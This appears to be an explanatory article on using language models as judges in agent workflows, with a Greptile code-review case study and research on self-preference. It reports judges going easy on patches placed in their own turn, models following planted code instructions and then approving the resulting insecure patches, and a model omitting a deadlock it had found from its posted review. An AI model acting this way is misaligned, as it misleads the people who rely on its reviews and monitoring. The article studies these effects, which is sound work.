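# Asking a language model to grade its own output in agent workflows: accuracy, cost and delay

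## What a judge call is and what "random" means for its verdicts

A judge call is an extra call to a large language model (LLM), made only to score or accept an existing output. Software teams use judge calls as quality filters in automated pipelines. One call writes something, another grades it, and the program drops or redoes whatever grades badly. The method comes from research on chatbots. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 in place of human raters to compare chat assistants, and called the approach "LLM-as-a-judge". Its judge compared whole models over many questions, so single mistakes could partly cancel out, whereas a single mistake in a filter can make the program reject a good output or keep a bad one.

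### The pipeline around the call

An inference call sends text to a model and returns the text it generates. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the program must resend everything the model should take into account. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, distinguishes workflows, where models and tools follow predefined code paths, from agents, where the model directs its own steps and chooses its own tools. Judge calls occur in both. In the looped version, which Anthropic calls "evaluator-optimizer", one call generates a response, another evaluates it and gives feedback, and the cycle repeats. The guide recommends this loop when the criteria are clear and refinement measurably improves the result. It also notes that agentic systems often cost more and have higher latency (the time from triggering a pipeline to receiving its result) in exchange for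 better results.

A bot that reviews code can use a judge call to filter its comments. When a developer opens a pull request to propose a change, the bot's first inference call reads the diff (the lines added and removed) and the code around it, and writes, say, ten comments. A judge call then reads each comment next to the lines it concerns and returns a severity from 1 to 10, and the program posts only the comments that score 7 or more. Daksh, a co-founder of the code review company Greptile, describes a filter of this kind at the company in *make llms shut up*, a post adapted from a December 2024 talk. Of the comments Greptile's bot had been writing, about 19% were good, 2% were wrong and 79% were nits, true comments that the developer does not care about, so a useful judge would have had to pick out the good 19%.

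### What the judge returns, and which model it is

A judge call can return a score on a scale, a plain accept or reject, or a choice between two outputs (pairwise comparison). A score is the most flexible for a filter, since the team can move the cut-off later without changing the prompt. Pairwise comparison suits a bot that has drafted two versions of a comment and must post one. It doesn't show whether either version is worth posting, since both may be nits. It also scales poorly, since ten comments make 45 pairs. However, Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to shift more than pairwise choices when the judge model changes.

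Any of these forms can include a reference answer for the judge to compare against, which can help a lot. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten mathematics questions, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution. A review bot seldom has a reference answer, because that would be a list of the bugs in the pull request, which is what the team wants the bot to produce.

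*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) defines a judge as one model combined with one prompt that holds the criteria. By that definition, a team that rewrites the severity rubric in its prompt has a new judge, and the old accuracy figures no longer apply to it.

A judge call can go to the same model that wrote the output, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes this possibility in its definition of the method. A judge call to the same model is self-evaluation, and a program can set it up in more than one way. Chat models receive a conversation as a series of turns, some marked as the user's and some as the assistant's (the model's own). The program can ask for a grade in the same conversation where the model wrote the comment, so the comment is in an earlier assistant turn. Or it can open a new conversation and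 paste the comment into the user's turn, which is called fresh-context judging. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compares both arrangements and a third, in which the model writes the output and its grade in a single reply. Teams use the single reply for the same purpose, but it isn't strictly a judge call because it needs no extra call. The program can also send the comment to a different model.

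### Measuring a judge against the truth

Measuring a judge's accuracy requires a ground truth, which is the label that determines whether each verdict is right or wrong. It can be a test result, a human rating or a developer's later action. For the review bot, a natural label is whether the developer changed the code in response to the comment before merging. This label is imperfect, since a hurried developer may skip a good comment, but it does not depend on any model's judgment.

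When a judge filters outputs, the base rate is the share that are good before filtering, here 19%. Precision is the share of passed outputs that are good, and recall is the share of good outputs that pass. AUROC, which needs no cut-off, is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen good output above a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

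The table applies these measures to three invented judges, each judging 100 comments at Greptile's base rate. It also gives raw agreement (the share of verdicts that match the labels) and Cohen's kappa, which corrects raw agreement for the matches expected by chance.

| Judge | Comments passed | Good ones among them | Precision | Recall | AUROC | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
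| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% | 0.50 | 81% | 0 |
| Passes 30 at random | 30 | 5.7 on average | 19% | 30% | 0.50 | 62% | 0 |
| Passes 30 with some skill | 30 | 12 | 40% | 63% | 0.70 | 75% | 0.34 |

A random filter reduces the number of comments the bot posts but leaves precision at the base rate, because it discards good and bad comments at the same rate. The skilled judge doubles precision, though it still discards 7 of the 19 good comments. Its precision also depends on the share of incoming comments that are good. If that share were half and the judge kept passing the same fraction of each kind, its precision would be 74% instead of 40%, while its recall and AUROC would not change. A precision figure from another pipeline therefore means little without the base rate.

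The raw-agreement column puts the judges in the wrong order. Because 81% of the comments are unwanted, a judge that rejects everything matches the labels 81% of the time, and beats the only judge in the table that can tell good comments from bad. Kappa repairs this:

κ = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)

Here po is the observed agreement and pe is the agreement expected if the two raters' verdicts were independent. *Beyond kappa*, a paper on agreement in diagnostic ratings, calculates pe by multiplying the rates at which the two raters use each verdict, then adding the products. For the judge that rejects everything, 100% of the verdicts and 81% of the labels are "reject", so pe = 1.00 × 0.81 + 0 × 0.19 = 0.81. Observed agreement is also 0.81, so the numerator and kappa are both zero. For the skilled judge, pe = 0.70 × 0.81 + 0.30 × 0.19 = 0.624, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.624) / (1 − 0.624), or about 0.34.

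*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) criticizes kappa because two raters who agree on 85% of cases can get a kappa of 0.70 when the two classes are about equally common, but 0.32 when one class dominates. In another of its tables, agreement is 90% and kappa is slightly below zero. The paper treats such results as paradoxes and recommends the B-statistic instead, which stays closer to raw agreement. That makes the B-statistic worse than kappa for evaluating a filter. The judge that rejects everything gets a B-statistic of 0.81, and in the table with 90% agreement the two raters never agree on a case of the rare class, which for a review bot would be the good comments. The criticism does hold for comparisons, because two judges can't be ranked by a kappa of 0.3 at one base rate and a kappa of 0.5 at another.

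Published gaps between agreement and kappa also need careful reading. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of open-ended questions with expert votes on pairs of answers. They concluded that "85% agreement" there corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance and put the chance baseline near one third, but with that baseline, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78. The 85% figure leaves out every pair that the human raters called a tie, and the ties probably explain much of the remaining difference. Anyone who reports both numbers should compute them on the same items.

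### Two faults that both look random

Daksh called the model's judgment of its own comments "nearly random", which could describe two different faults. A judge may be unstable, giving the same comment a 4 now and a 9 a minute later. Or its errors may be steady, so that a comment gets the same score every time, but the score is unrelated to whether developers want the comment. Suppose the bot writes one comment about a crash, which the developer fixes, and another about a variable name, which the developer ignores. Two invented judges grade each comment three times.

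| Judge | Scores for the crash | Scores for the variable name | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable | 5, 9, 10 | 8, 2, 5 | 8 and 5 |
| Steadily wrong | 5, 5, 5 | 8, 8, 8 | 5 and 8 |

On the first call the two judges return identical scores, and with a cut-off of 7 both drop the comment about the crash and post the nit. Grading each comment once therefore doesn't show whether a judge is unstable or consistently wrong. A low AUROC from a single run doesn't show this either, because both faults pull it towards 0.5.

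The team can check a judge's stability without labels by sending the same comments through the same prompt several times and counting how often the verdict stays the same. Norman and colleagues advise at least three runs with response caching off, since a cache would return the stored answer and make any judge look perfectly stable. Results vary a good deal by judge and task. In *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), the most stable judge gave the same MT-Bench verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Rewording the prompt between runs is a stricter check. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) includes it in an initial phase without human ratings, and compares a judge with people only if the judge passes.

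A judge's consistent errors show up only when its scores are compared with ground truth. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) tested two small judge models for repeatability and for agreement with human scores. Nine people scored 300 short answers from 0 to 100, and each model scored every answer three times. One model, LLaMA-3-8B, gave the same score on all three runs for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the human average. Disagreement among the human raters doesn't explain this, since their scores correlated with one another at 0.967 on average. A team that ran only the repeat test would have approved this judge. Both models are small and old by current standards, so little can be inferred from the study about how well a leading model would grade.

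Pairwise judges can also make the same error repeatedly because of the order of the answers. A judge that always prefers the first answer would return the same verdict on every repeat, but that verdict would give no information about which answer is better. Swapping the answers and asking again reveals this bias.

### Why averaging cures only instability

Much of the variation between runs comes from a setting called temperature. A model draws each next word from a probability distribution, and temperature controls how likely it is to pick a word other than the most probable one. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges score student essays repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7, then reran part of the work at 0. Temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between runs, depending on the judge.

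The other common remedy is to call the judge several times and take the mean. Write the score of comment i on run r as

score(i, r) = s(i) + e(i, r)

where s(i) is the value to which the judge's scores for that comment would settle after very many calls, and e is noise with mean zero and variance σ². If the noise is independent from run to run, the mean of k calls has noise variance σ²/k, so nine calls cut the typical wobble to a third. The term s(i) does not move. If s(i) is higher for comments that developers want, averaging uncovers a useful signal. If it is unrelated to what they want, averaging delivers a more exact version of a useless number. Even an unstable judge gains nothing unless there is a signal under the noise: one that rolled a ten-sided die for every comment would average out to 5.5 for all of them.

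Majority votes on accept or reject behave the same way. If a judge accepts a particular good comment 60% of the time, the majority of three independent calls accepts it about 65% of the time. If the judge accepts it only 40% of the time, the majority accepts it about 35% of the time, so voting makes the wrong verdict more likely.

Sunkavalli measured how much of the variation in judges' scores could be reduced by averaging repeated calls. On 977 practice essays that students wrote for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, marked out of 1,000, run-to-run noise made up 7.8% of the variance. Judges' disagreements over particular essays made up 14.3%, and differences in overall harshness 16.7%. Averaging three calls instead of using one would cut the 7.8% to about 2.6% but would not reduce the other two, which is why Sunkavalli says repetition makes a biased estimate more precise. Nine of the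 12 judges already passed the study's threshold for repeatability with a single call, but no judge's correlation with the human scores exceeded 0.56.

Harshness is the part of a judge's steady error that a team can fix easily. A judge that scores every comment two points too low still ranks them correctly, so its AUROC is unchanged, and lowering the cut-off from 7 to 5 restores the filter. Finding the right shift takes labels, though, and a shift cannot fix a wrong ranking. When Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to correct each judge's average offset, the typical error on other essays fell from 191 points to 160.

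Having the model check its own verdict doesn't seem to help either. Biskupski and Kleber gave six models their own first judgments and asked them to correct any mistakes. F1, which combines precision and recall, fell for nearly every combination of model and prompt. The loss was about 0.01 for GPT-4o and larger for the smallest models.

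## Greptile's severity filter, which graded nearly at random

Greptile added a judge call because its bot wrote too many comments. *How to Make LLMs Shut Up*, a post by co-founder Soohoon Choi (2024), reports that the bot left as many as 10 comments on a pull request with 20 changes, and that developers began to ignore all of them. Another co-founder, Daksh Gupta, submitted the post to the forum Hacker News, where his answers to readers supply some details it leaves out.

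Greptile needed to label each comment to decide which ones to cut. It considered using GitHub's thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, but chose to scan later commits for changes that responded to a comment. By this measure, the bot's address rate, the share of its comments that developers act on before merging, was 19%. Only 2% of the comments were wrong, so a perfect fact-checker would have raised the rate to just 19.4% (19 of the remaining 98). The other 79% were nits, so a useful filter had to predict what developers cared about.

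Greptile first tried rewording the bot's prompt, but no wording reduced the nits without also reducing the critical comments. The company then added examples of good and bad comments to the prompt (few-shot prompting), and the bot got worse. Choi attributes this to the model picking up superficial features of the examples.

In *Models are worse at reviewing their own code* (2026), Greptile researcher Rodrigo Caridad found a similar trade-off when testing a much newer model, OpenAI's GPT 5.5, as a code reviewer. Caridad traced its low recall to built-in instructions to keep noise down. In one review, the model identified a deadlock in the code while reasoning but left it out of the comments it posted. Telling the model to aim for 7 to 10 comments brought recall back up.

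### The judge and its undefined scale

Greptile's second attempt was the severity judge, with its cut-off of 7. Choi reports that the grades were "nearly random" and that the extra inference call made the bot "extremely slow".

The company tried other ways of getting a severity grade, and some did better. Posting as dakshgupta (2024), Gupta told Hacker News readers that one version had returned the comment first and then its severity, as two fields of a single reply. A model generates text from left to right, so it can only take the comment into account if the severity comes second. Putting the severity last made the results "much better but not quite good enough", and it avoided the delay of a judge call. Another version had the model tag trivial comments as nitpicks. This also helped, but the model tagged critical issues too often for the company to accept.

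When a reader asked whether the judge's prompt had spelled out any criteria, dakshgupta replied that Greptile had not tried this, and that even defining each number on the scale would probably help. The cut-off was therefore 7 on a scale with undefined numbers. Without definitions, a model may give most comments a 7 or an 8, and a fixed cut-off then removes very few of them, even if their ranking is somewhat informative.

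### What a rise to 55% requires

A random filter leaves the address rate at 19% on average, but it can remove every good comment from an individual pull request. If the bot writes ten comments, two of them good, and the filter keeps three at random, there is a 47% chance that the developer sees neither good comment.

Greptile later reached an address rate of over 55% by another method, which gives a target to measure the judge against. Let g be the share of good comments that a filter passes and b the share of bad ones. Filtering multiplies the odds that a posted comment is good by g/b:

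odds after = odds before × (g / b)

Raising precision from 19% to 55% raises the odds that a comment is good from 19/81, or 0.235, to 55/45, or 1.22. The filter must therefore pass good comments about 5.2 times as often as bad ones (g/b = 1.22/0.235). For a random filter the ratio is 1. The invented judge with an AUROC of 0.70, which doubled precision to 40%, has a ratio of only 2.8.

Several quite different filters meet this condition. The table shows three, with figures per 100 comments the bot writes. The last column gives the AUROC each filter would need if the scores of good and bad comments followed two bell curves of equal width.

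| Good comments kept | Bad comments let through | Comments posted | Good ones among them | AUROC needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 17% | 31 | 17 | 0.94 |
| 60% | 12% | 21 | 11 | 0.85 |
| 30% | 6% | 10 | 6 | 0.77 |

All three rows have an address rate of 55%, yet the last filter discards 70% of the comments that developers wanted. A bot can score well on address rate by posting few comments. A Hacker News reader raised this objection, and dakshgupta accepted it, adding that the company had also begun to track addressed comments per changed file. A team that filters its own bot needs a similar count alongside the rate.

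### The filter that replaced the judge

After the judge failed, Choi concluded that nits are subjective and that the standard varies from team to team. Greptile considered fine-tuning, which means training a model further on one's own data, and rejected it because of the cost, the speed and the loss of freedom to switch models. It turned to embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The filter works as follows:

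1. For each team, the system stores the embeddings of past comments in a database. It records which ones developers addressed or upvoted and which ones they downvoted.
2. When the bot writes a new comment, the system computes its embedding and compares it with the stored ones by cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b this is a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.
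3. If the similarity exceeds a threshold for at least three different downvoted comments, the system blocks the new comment.
4. If the new comment is also that close to three upvoted ones, it passes. A comment that matches neither group passes too.

Suppose a team has downvoted four requests to add documentation to small functions. The bot's next such request closely resembles all four, so the filter blocks it. A comment about a race condition resembles nothing in the database, so the filter posts it, as it would any unfamiliar comment. The judge, by contrast, let through only comments it scored 7 or higher.

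Choi says the method works because most nits fall into a small number of clusters. Within two weeks of the release, the address rate among existing users rose from 19% to over 55%. If the bot kept writing the same mix of comments, the filter must have blocked at least 65 of every 100, even if it blocked none that developers would have addressed. On Hacker News, dakshgupta said that a typical customer, with at least 20 engineers, produces enough downvotes for the filter to show results within a workday or two and become fairly stable within a week.

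Unlike a severity judge, the filter may block comments because of their subject, since embeddings capture a comment's subject as well as its type. If developers downvote several comments about one class in the code, the filter may start to block every comment about that class, including a report of a real bug. dakshgupta called this the method's biggest pitfall and said the comparison with upvoted comments only partly prevents it.

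### How much the case proves

Choi published no judge scores, sample size, model name or timings, so nobody outside the company can use the post to calculate an AUROC or tell whether the judge was unstable or consistently wrong. "Nearly random" is an engineer's believable summary of a result, but it gives no figure to compare with another judge.

Another problem is that the judge rated severity, while the label recorded whether a developer changed the code. Suppose half of Greptile's customers want comments about missing documentation and half ignore them. A judge that can't tell which team a comment is for must rate both halves alike, so its AUROC on those comments is 0.5 however capable the model is. The embedding filter used each team's past reactions. Greptile gave examples to the model that wrote the comments, but Choi mentions none for the judge. The comparison therefore favours the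 filter and doesn't show how a judge would do if its prompt included comments that the team had accepted and rejected.

Greptile's later figures also suggest that a comment can be useful without being severe. In Greptile's *AI Code Reviews*, a guide with data from the third quarter of 2026, 53% of the issues flagged since March are critical problems or defects and 47% are quality issues, such as naming or dead code. Developers changed code in response to 61% of comments that quarter. The periods differ slightly, but even if developers acted on every critical problem and defect, they must also have acted on some quality comments, which a strict severity filter would have removed.

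The improvement to 55% has a weakness of its own, since it compares the same users before and after the release. A new model or a change in the kind of code under review could account for part of it. Greptile's two later product launches used A/B tests, which run both versions during the same period. Gupta (2026), in *Greptile v4 + New Pricing*, and Gupta (2026), in *Greptile v5*, give these results:

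| Published | Comparison | Address rate | Positive replies per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Before and after the embedding filter | 19% to over 55% | not given |
| March 2026 | Version 3 against version 4, A/B test | 30% to 43% | 0.31 to 0.52 |
| August 2026 | Version 4 against version 5, A/B test | 52% to 66% | 0.27 to 0.34 |

Version 4's address rate was 43% in the first test and 52% in the second, about five months later, while its positive replies per pull request fell by half. So the address rate can move by nine points under the same version name, perhaps because the customers or the software changed. The 36-point rise in 2024 was four times as large and came within two weeks, so drift of this size probably doesn't explain it. Version 3's 30% rate in 2026 doesn't show that the filter had stopped working, because the customers and the way of deciding what counts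 as addressed may both have changed since 2024.

The March test is also better evidence of a good review bot than a higher address rate alone, because addressed comments per pull request rose from 0.92 to 1.60. Dividing these figures by the address rates gives about 3.1 posted comments per pull request for version 3 and 3.7 for version 4, so the new version posted more comments and developers acted on a larger share of them. A filter alone can't produce both changes, because it only removes comments.

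### What Greptile has shipped since

Greptile still uses LLM judges for other questions. In the March test, an LLM judged whether a developer had addressed a comment. That is probably easier than grading severity, because the evidence is in the comment and the later code, and the answer doesn't depend on a team's taste. But the company's headline figure therefore depends on a judge whose accuracy Gupta doesn't give.

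Severity grades have also come back. In *AI Code Review*, Gupta (2025) listed "self-assessing comment severity" among the steps an AI reviewer might take. According to Greptile's *Changelog* (2026), every inline comment has carried a badge from P0 (critical) to P2 (medium) since March 2026. Customers can also set a severity threshold from 1 to 3, according to Greptile's *Controlling Nitpickiness*. It advises teams that still get too many comments to give the learning system two to three weeks to adapt.

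That learning system now takes ignored comments into account, while the 2024 filter counted only downvotes against a comment. According to Greptile's *Reducing Nitpicks*, the bot stops making a type of comment once a team has ignored it three or more times, unless it concerns a critical bug. To apply this exception, some part of the system must still judge severity. A mistake there could hide a serious bug from a team that only wanted fewer remarks about style.

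The bot also gives each pull request a confidence score from 0 to 5, which rates the developer's change as a whole and doesn't filter the bot's comments. According to Greptile's *Anatomy of a Review*, the score depends on the number and severity of the issues found, the complexity of the change and how well the code fits the rest of the codebase. In the third quarter of 2026, 83% of pull requests scored 4 or 5 and took a median of 1.3 hours to merge, against 3.0 hours for those that scored 1 to 3. This gap is weak evidence that the score is accurate, because complex changes take longer to merge anyway and developers who see a low score may stop to fix things.

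Greptile calls the score a triage tool and warns that a pull request with a high score can still have problems. Even so, a feature in beta since June 2026 lets the bot approve low-risk pull requests after a clean 5 out of 5. It never approves changes to sensitive areas such as authentication, billing and database migrations.

Two other additions make the review less dependent on a single model's opinion. Since July 2026, an experimental feature has detected which company's model wrote a pull request and sent it to the other company's model for review. Caridad had found that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5 caught 60% to 62% of serious bugs in each other's code but only 50% to 54% in their own. The second addition, TREX, is an external check that writes tests for a pull request and runs them in a sandbox. Greptile reports that it caught 20% more bugs in the company's evaluations.

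## Who should judge: the author model, the same model in a fresh context, or another model

Greptile began sending some pull requests to another company's model after finding in tests that models missed more of the serious bugs in their own code. A team that adds a judge call has a similar choice between the author model in its original conversation, the same model in a fresh context, and a different model. A fresh context removes the earlier conversation from the judge's input but leaves the model's knowledge unchanged, whereas a different model also brings different knowledge. Which change helps depends on why the author model judges badly.

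### Asking the author model to check its answer

Several papers in 2023 reported that language models could improve their answers by criticizing them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this without outside feedback, a setting called intrinsic self-correction. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then answered again with the review in its context. On 200 grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. Only nine of its first answers were wrong, so even a low rate of needless changes to the other 191 lowered accuracy.

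The earlier papers found gains because they used the known correct answers to decide when to stop. With that help, GPT-4 reached 97.5% on the same test. Without it, the model had no way to identify its wrong answers, which is what a judge call is supposed to do.

Rewording the request for a review changed the size of the loss but never produced a gain. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to report any serious problems, it lost seven right answers out of 200 in the first round. When they asked it to verify the answer and explain, it lost one. Some gains reported in earlier papers came from instructions that appeared only in the review prompt. On a constrained writing task, the original prompts scored 53.0 at first and 61.1 after self-correction, which took seven calls. When Huang and colleagues moved the missing instructions into the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and self-correction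 then lowered the score to 75.1. A team whose judge prompt contains criteria that the writing prompt lacks should therefore try moving them into the writing prompt before adding a judge.

A workflow can also use extra model calls to generate new answers instead of criticizing existing ones. Huang and colleagues compared a debate among copies of GPT-3.5 with a majority vote over separate answers to mathematics problems. With nine responses each, the debate scored 83.0% and the vote scored 88.2%. Voting works on these problems because the answers are numbers that a program can compare, but it is harder to apply to review comments.

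These experiments predate reasoning models, which generate many intermediate steps before they answer. They also combined judging with rewriting, whereas a filter that only drops outputs can discard a right answer but can't turn it into a wrong one. And because each review took place in the conversation that contained the answer, the results don't show whether the model or the conversation caused the poor results.

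### Self-preference and the benign explanation

A judge shows self-preference when it rates its own outputs above texts that people consider equally good. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested for this using summaries of 2,000 news articles. The study gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of unlabeled summaries, one written by the model itself and the other by another model or a person. Separate prompts asked each model which summary was better and which one it had written. GPT-4 recognized its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, and all three models favored their own.

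Panickssery and colleagues had no human ratings of these summaries, so they partly inferred bias by comparing the models' preferences. If, hypothetically, GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's 60% of the time, the shares add up to 130%, so at least one model must be overrating itself. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. Recognition accuracy rose above 90%, and self-preference rose with it roughly linearly. They read this as evidence that recognition causes self-preference, but concede that a correlation can't prove it.

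A model could also favor its own text without recognizing it. Khullar and colleagues credit this idea to a 2024 paper by Wataoka and others, which explains self-preference by familiarity. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a model's predictions. A model writes by choosing probable words, so its own text has low perplexity, and a judge that rewards low perplexity will favor it. Self-preference could also come from commitment, because a model may tend to stay consistent with an answer that appears in the conversation as its own turn.

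Self-preference may also be harmless, since a strong model could prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and short programs, all with checkable answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers measured judging quality only on pairs with exactly one correct answer. When the judge Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time.

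This figure supports the benign explanation, but it doesn't show that the judge can detect its own errors. A model that is right in 95 of 100 such pairs would choose correctly 95% of the time by always picking its own answer, without comparing the two answers. A filter is tested by the pairs where the judge's own answer is wrong and the other is right. In these, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on the knowledge questions.

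Chen and colleagues also found that models that did a task well tended to judge it well, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 across the three tasks. They recommend measuring how well a model performs a task before using it as a judge of that task. A model that grades its own output is therefore likely to be least reliable as a judge when its output is wrong.

### How much of the preference is favoritism

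A judge that can't solve a problem may be unable to recognize any wrong answer to it, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took questions where the judge's own answer had lost to a better reference answer, and found other models' answers that had lost to the same reference. The judge then compared each losing answer with the reference. Favoritism is the difference between two probabilities:

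favoritism = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks another model's worse answer)

If a judge picks its own wrong answer 50% of the time and other models' wrong answers 48% of the time, only two percentage points are due to favoritism, and the other 48 are ordinary error.

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies in this way, with 37,448 comparisons. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and the results of about half of the experiments were no longer statistically significant. The effect reversed for the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had studied, where GPT-4 picked its own inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points less often than other models' inferior summaries. This reversal is based on only 163 summaries and depends on another model, GPT-5, having judged which ones were inferior.

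Some favoritism remained. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answers to knowledge questions 19 points more often than other models' wrong answers, and for Llama-3.3-70B the gap was 23 points. But the Llama model showed no favoritism in mathematics, so a model's bias varies with the task.

When the judge is used as a filter, an error that gets through because the judge is uncertain does the same harm as one that gets through because of favoritism, so the control matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If most bad verdicts come from uncertainty, hiding the author's identity will do little, and a different model will help only if it can recognize errors that the first model can't.

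Tests of newer models also find little self-preference when the judge doesn't know who wrote the output. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), GPT-OSS-120b scored its own summaries within 1.5 points of the consensus of three other judges, although the design could have missed a small bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used outputs that contained none of the author's own prose. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each picked sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then scored one another's sets from 1 to 7.

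Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher average scores than the other sets. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked its sets among the best. Chae and colleagues corrected for the quality of the sets and the harshness of the judges. They also excluded two judges that barely distinguished between sets. On every criterion, at least 81% of those judges' ratings fell on two adjacent scores. After these adjustments, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

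They regard this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because each model's choices were distinctive. A simple classifier identified the model that had chosen a set 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. However, the models hadn't written any of the sentences, so the experiment tests familiar choices better than familiar wording.

### The same patch in the model's own turn

Blind comparisons can't show whether the conversation itself affects a model's ratings. Khullar and colleagues tested this in ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI by keeping the output fixed and changing where it appeared. They were looking for self-attribution bias, which they define as a rise in a model's rating when the format of the conversation implies that the model wrote the output.

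In the correctness experiment, models wrote patches for issues from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems with tests. The researchers chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be common. They ran the official tests on each patch to check whether it was correct, and asked for a correctness score of up to 10. Unlike Greptile's severity scale, this scale had written definitions, such as 9 or 10 for a patch that should pass all tests.

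The table gives the AUROC for patches written by GPT-5.

| Judge | Where the patch appears | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | User's turn in a new conversation (baseline) | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 | The model's own previous turn | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 | The same reply as the score | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Inserted as if it were the judge's own previous turn | 0.99 |

The study describes the 0.99 baseline in two ways. Khullar and colleagues define the baseline as fresh-context judging with no author named, and they first report 0.99 for a model rating its own patches in that format. But the accompanying plot compares GPT-5's ratings of its own code with Claude Sonnet 4's ratings of the same code. A post about the study, *Self Attribution Bias When AI Monitors Go Easy on Themselves*, also gives 0.99 as the result for another model's patches. The drop to 0.92 and 0.89 comes from the conversation alone if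 the baseline is a model rating its own patches, but it combines a change of conversation with a change of judge if the baseline is one model rating another's.

Other results in the study support the first description. When models rated patches in the baseline format, they were barely more lenient towards their own patches than towards other models'. This suggests that a fresh context removed most of the bias without a second model.

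A commenter on the post also wondered how informative the scores were, because almost all the judges seemed to give GPT-5's patches lower average scores than patches from GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model. This fits poorly with a nearly perfect baseline of 0.99, so the drop between formats is better evidence than the baseline.

Most of the inflation was in the scores of patches that failed the tests, while the scores of passing patches rose less. This is worse than uniform leniency, which a higher cut-off would correct, because it narrows the gap between wrong and right patches and makes them harder to rank correctly. Approvals also shifted in an experiment where the models had followed instructions planted in the code and written insecure patches. The models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when the format implied that they had written it.

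Even so, an AUROC of 0.89 is far from random. Under the bell-curve assumption applied earlier to Greptile's target, a comment filter with that AUROC could raise the address rate from 19% to 55% while keeping about 75% of the comments that developers want. At 0.92 it would keep about 84%, and at 0.99 nearly all. These figures aren't a forecast for such a filter, because predicting what developers care about is a different task from judging a patch. But they make it unlikely that self-attribution alone produced Greptile's nearly random grades.

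### Labels, reasoning and tests on fixed examples

The bias does not seem to come from knowing who wrote the patch. Khullar and colleagues showed models identical insecure patches in the baseline format and either said that the judge had written them, said that another model had, or did not mention authorship. Each model's average ratings on a ten-point scale usually differed by no more than half a point across these three conditions. The ratings shifted much more when the patch appeared in the model's own earlier turn.

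When the researchers inserted another model's patch into a judge's previous turn, the inflation often disappeared. The strongest effect required both the model's own text and its position in the conversation. This pattern is compatible with commitment, but also with some form of recognition that works only in context. Khullar and colleagues leave the cause to future work.

Chae and colleagues did find that labels affected scores. They paired story sets that a judge had scored almost equally in the blind test, then described each set as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model. All ten judges gave higher scores to sets labeled as their own, by 0.43 points on average, whether or not the label was true. Claude Opus 4.7 raised the scores of sets labeled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered the scores of sets labeled as another model's. For research proposals scored from 1 to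 10, the "your own selection" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points but lowered the score for feasibility.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A shift of 0.43 points covers about 7% of a scale from 1 to 7, and half a point covers 5% of a scale from 0 to 10. Labels seem to have a small effect, which a study of large shifts can reasonably treat as minor. The effect could still change the verdict on an output close to the cut-off. Chae and colleagues haven't tested whether it occurs on tasks with checkable answers. Leaving authorship out of the judge's prompt would avoid it at no extra cost.

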